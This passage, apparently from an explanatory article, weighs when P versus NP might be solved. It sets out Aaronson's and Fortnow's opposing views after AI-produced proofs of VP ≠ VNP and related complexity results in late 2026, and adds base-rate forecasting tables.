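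A table with 20 rows has 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs cause so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in several thousand steps, with a method taught to first-year students. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the work in the best known methods roughly doubles with every extra row. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In the dormitory example, that means counting the acceptable groups of a hundred students, not only deciding whether one exists.

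Valiant suggested comparing the determinant and the permanent using algebraic circuits, which start from the table's entries and some constants, can only add and multiply, and can reuse any earlier result. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that such circuits can compute in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the table's size. VNP contains the formulas that add up a VP formula over exponentially many cases. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest formulas in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that no family of small circuits computes the permanent.

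Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs circuits of size at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* and large enough *n*. Since 2^(log *n*) is *n*, this equals *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3). That power grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, but it does so very slowly. If *c* were 1, the power would be 2.2 for a table with a thousand rows and would reach 10 only at 2^1000 rows. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both are far below the 2^*n* or so that the best known methods take.

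Specialists called VP versus VNP a warm-up for P versus NP because it asks the same kind of question in a setting with fewer tricks available. Algebraic circuits have to produce the correct formula for all numbers, while an ordinary program can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), a proof of the harder result, P ≠ NP in a strong form, would also prove VP ≠ VNP, but the reverse implication is not known.

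Experts had correctly predicted which problem would be solved next, but they were wrong about the method. For about 25 years, researchers in a programme called geometric complexity theory had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced geometry and the theory of symmetry, as a step towards P versus NP. Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of this work. It divides the problem into two cases and settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization, as Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Diagonalization is a 19th-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

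### Aaronson's case for a proof soon

Scott Aaronson was 97% sure that P ≠ NP until October 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard NP problem about logical formulas must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof does not show that P = NP, because running times can grow more slowly than an exponential and still faster than any fixed power, and it does not provide a practical shortcut (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). But it did refute a stronger version of the usual belief that P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that computer scientists should give P = NP "a little more weight" (Raw Story, 2026, *'God help us'*).

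Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, as he writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). In odds, he moved from 32:1 to 19:1 and then to 24:1. He treated the October result as evidence of 1.7 to 1 for P = NP and the November result as evidence of about 1.3 to 1 against it, so neither changed his mind much.

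His view of when a proof of P ≠ NP would come changed far more. In 2011 he did not know whether to expect one in decades, centuries or millennia. On 24 November 2026 he wrote that a proof might come the next day or in a year, and that nobody knew. OpenAI published two more results that evening, and the following day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he said he felt "in my bones" that a proof was "not far".

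One of those results concerns the multiplication of two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about *n*^2.81, and researchers spent the next half-century lowering the exponent without knowing how low it could go, though many believed it would reach 2. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that 2.25 is the limit. The other result concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that underlies most signal processing. It consists of a faster method than the standard one from the 1960s and a proof that no method of its type can be substantially faster.

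Aaronson's argument rests on the second half of each result. Finding a faster method takes one clever idea, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible method, which researchers had been almost unable to do. He had never expected proving any limit above 2 for multiplication to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If AI could prove such a limit in the same week as VP ≠ VNP, the general inability to prove limits of this kind may be ending.

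He also thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid a barrier that had blocked earlier attempts. A "natural" proof finds an easily recognised property that most functions have but no easily computed function has. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a proof of this kind strong enough to show P ≠ NP would also break codes that cryptographers believe are secure. Diagonalization doesn't rely on such a property, so the barrier doesn't apply to it.

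### Fortnow's case against

Diagonalization escapes the natural-proofs barrier but runs into an older one, relativization. Diagonalization proofs normally still hold when computers are given extra answers, but some sets of extra answers make P equal NP, so a proof that holds for all of them can't show that P and NP differ. A successful proof must get past both barriers and a third, algebrization, which covers certain proofs that translate logic into polynomials. In June, Fortnow made relativization part of his case in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026). He added that attempts to understand efficient computation by other means, such as circuits or algebraic geometry, had got stuck on much weaker kinds of computation.

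He illustrates the difficulty with an absurd algorithm that Gasarch made up for deciding whether a network contains *k* people who all know each other. It calculates a list of numbers from the network, called eigenvalues, and answers yes if any two in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/*k*. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those that make no sense to a person.

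Several readers disagreed. One replied that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem is short, yet it also rules out infinitely many algorithms, however slow. Another answered that Turing's proof is easier because it puts no limit on time. His method shows that no program can do a certain task, whereas P versus NP concerns tasks that programs can do given enough time.

Two of Fortnow's other reasons have weakened since June. He described a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the prize problems, and AI crossed it within 90 days. He also said he could not get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, but by November AI was producing Lean proofs of major results in complexity theory. He estimated that hundreds of problems had resisted AI for each success, while OpenAI's October run had about ten failures per success. These were general doubts about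 AI, and his reasons specific to P versus NP do not depend on them.

Fortnow replied to the November results before Aaronson's post. The multiplication, Fourier and VP ≠ VNP proofs all concern machines that do arithmetic on numbers but cannot read their digits, and such machines may be far weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow gives an example of how different the two can be. Testing whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero takes only a few random inputs, because a formula that is not zero everywhere is zero at very few points. The corresponding question about logical circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is one of the hardest problems in NP.

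Even a direct translation of VP ≠ VNP to ordinary circuits would not prove P ≠ NP. It would show that shallow circuits of moderate size cannot count the solutions to NP problems, which is weaker than showing that circuits of moderate size cannot solve NP problems. The new proofs do not imply even this weaker result. Fortnow therefore considers P versus NP still "far out of reach for man or machine".

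On 3 December he explained his position for new readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P ≠ NP, doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, and would be happy to be wrong about either. He thinks giving the problem to today's language models is like getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

A reader called Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's confidence would amount to confidence that people could not solve the problem in hundreds of years. Patrick compared the problem with the stacking of equal spheres, where somebody a few centuries ago could also have said that nobody would ever rule out all the possible arrangements. Thomas Hales did so in 1998 with techniques that did not exist when the question arose. Fortnow could reply with his caveman comparison,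 which implies that more effort of the same kind would not help. His real disagreement with Aaronson is over whether AI can supply ideas of a new kind, and the evidence is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) judged that even AI's best results had applied known techniques. The VP ≠ VNP proofs arguably did so too, but they showed that known techniques could reach much further than the specialists had thought.

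### What the simple rules give

A forecaster could ignore all of this and use only the problem's age. P versus NP is 55 years old, counting from 1971, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of *k*/(55 + *k* + 1) for a solution within *k* years.

| Method | Within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.59% a year | 0.6% | 6% |
| Constant 1% a year | 1.0% | 10% |
| Constant 1.4% a year, implied by Gasarch's 2019 poll | 1.4% | 13% |
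| Laplace's rule, counting from John Nash's letter of 1955 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1971 | 1.8% | 15% |

These estimates are closer to Fortnow's view than to Aaronson's. If Fortnow's "lifetime" means another 25 years, the chance that he is right is 78% at the 1% rate and 69% by Laplace's rule, both lower than his own confidence.

All five rows come from the years before AI, and the test at the start of 2026 shows how far off such rates can be. Applying the 2026 rate directly would be the opposite mistake. Two of the six open prize problems were solved that year, and at that rate P versus NP would have a 98% chance of being solved within ten years, but those two may have been the ones that suited AI. OpenAI tried its model on all the open prize problems in September, and P versus NP was among those it did not solve.

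A compromise is to suppose that P versus NP is either within AI's reach, with a one-in-three chance of being solved each year, or out of reach, with the old 1% chance. The forecaster starts 2026 with some probability that the problem is within reach, lowers that probability because the year passed without a solution, and uses it to weight the average of the two chances.

| Belief at the start of 2026 that it is within reach | Belief at the end | Solution within one year | Within ten years |
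|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 16% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 45% |
| 90% | 86% | 29% | 86% |

The spread from 16% to 86% comes entirely from the first column, which can't be estimated by counting past conjectures. Someone who shares Fortnow's view of the barriers would start near 0% and end up at the 10% given by the constant rate. The November results should raise the number for anyone who thinks that proofs about arithmetic carry over to ordinary computers. The model also assumes that AI's reach is fixed, but it has been growing, so the lower rows may be too pessimistic about later years.

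Another estimate counts effort instead of years. Under Laplace's rule, if AI put a tenth as much work into the problem during the next year as people have done since 1971, the chance of a solution would be 5.5/61.5, or 9%. Companies have an obvious incentive to try. One of Aaronson's readers also pointed to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP. If Fortnow is right, an hour of an agent's work on this problem should count for almost nothing in this estimate.

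Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a probability with a date, so nobody can score their forecasts yet. If Aaronson's "not far" means an even chance within three years, or 21% a year, and Fortnow's view amounts to 0.5% a year, a proof in 2027 would favour Aaronson by 41 to 1. A year without a proof would favour Fortnow by only 1.25 to 1, and five such years by about 3 to 1.

Other results could distinguish between the two views sooner. In June Fortnow named two problems that he thinks should be vastly easier than P versus NP, but that he expected people using AI to fail to solve as well. One is to show that ordinary programs can replace random choices without an exponential slowdown. The other is to show that no program can solve the standard NP problem about logical formulas in time proportional to the square of the input's length. Both concern ordinary computers, so a proof of either, unlike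 another theorem about algebraic circuits, would answer his main objection to the November results.
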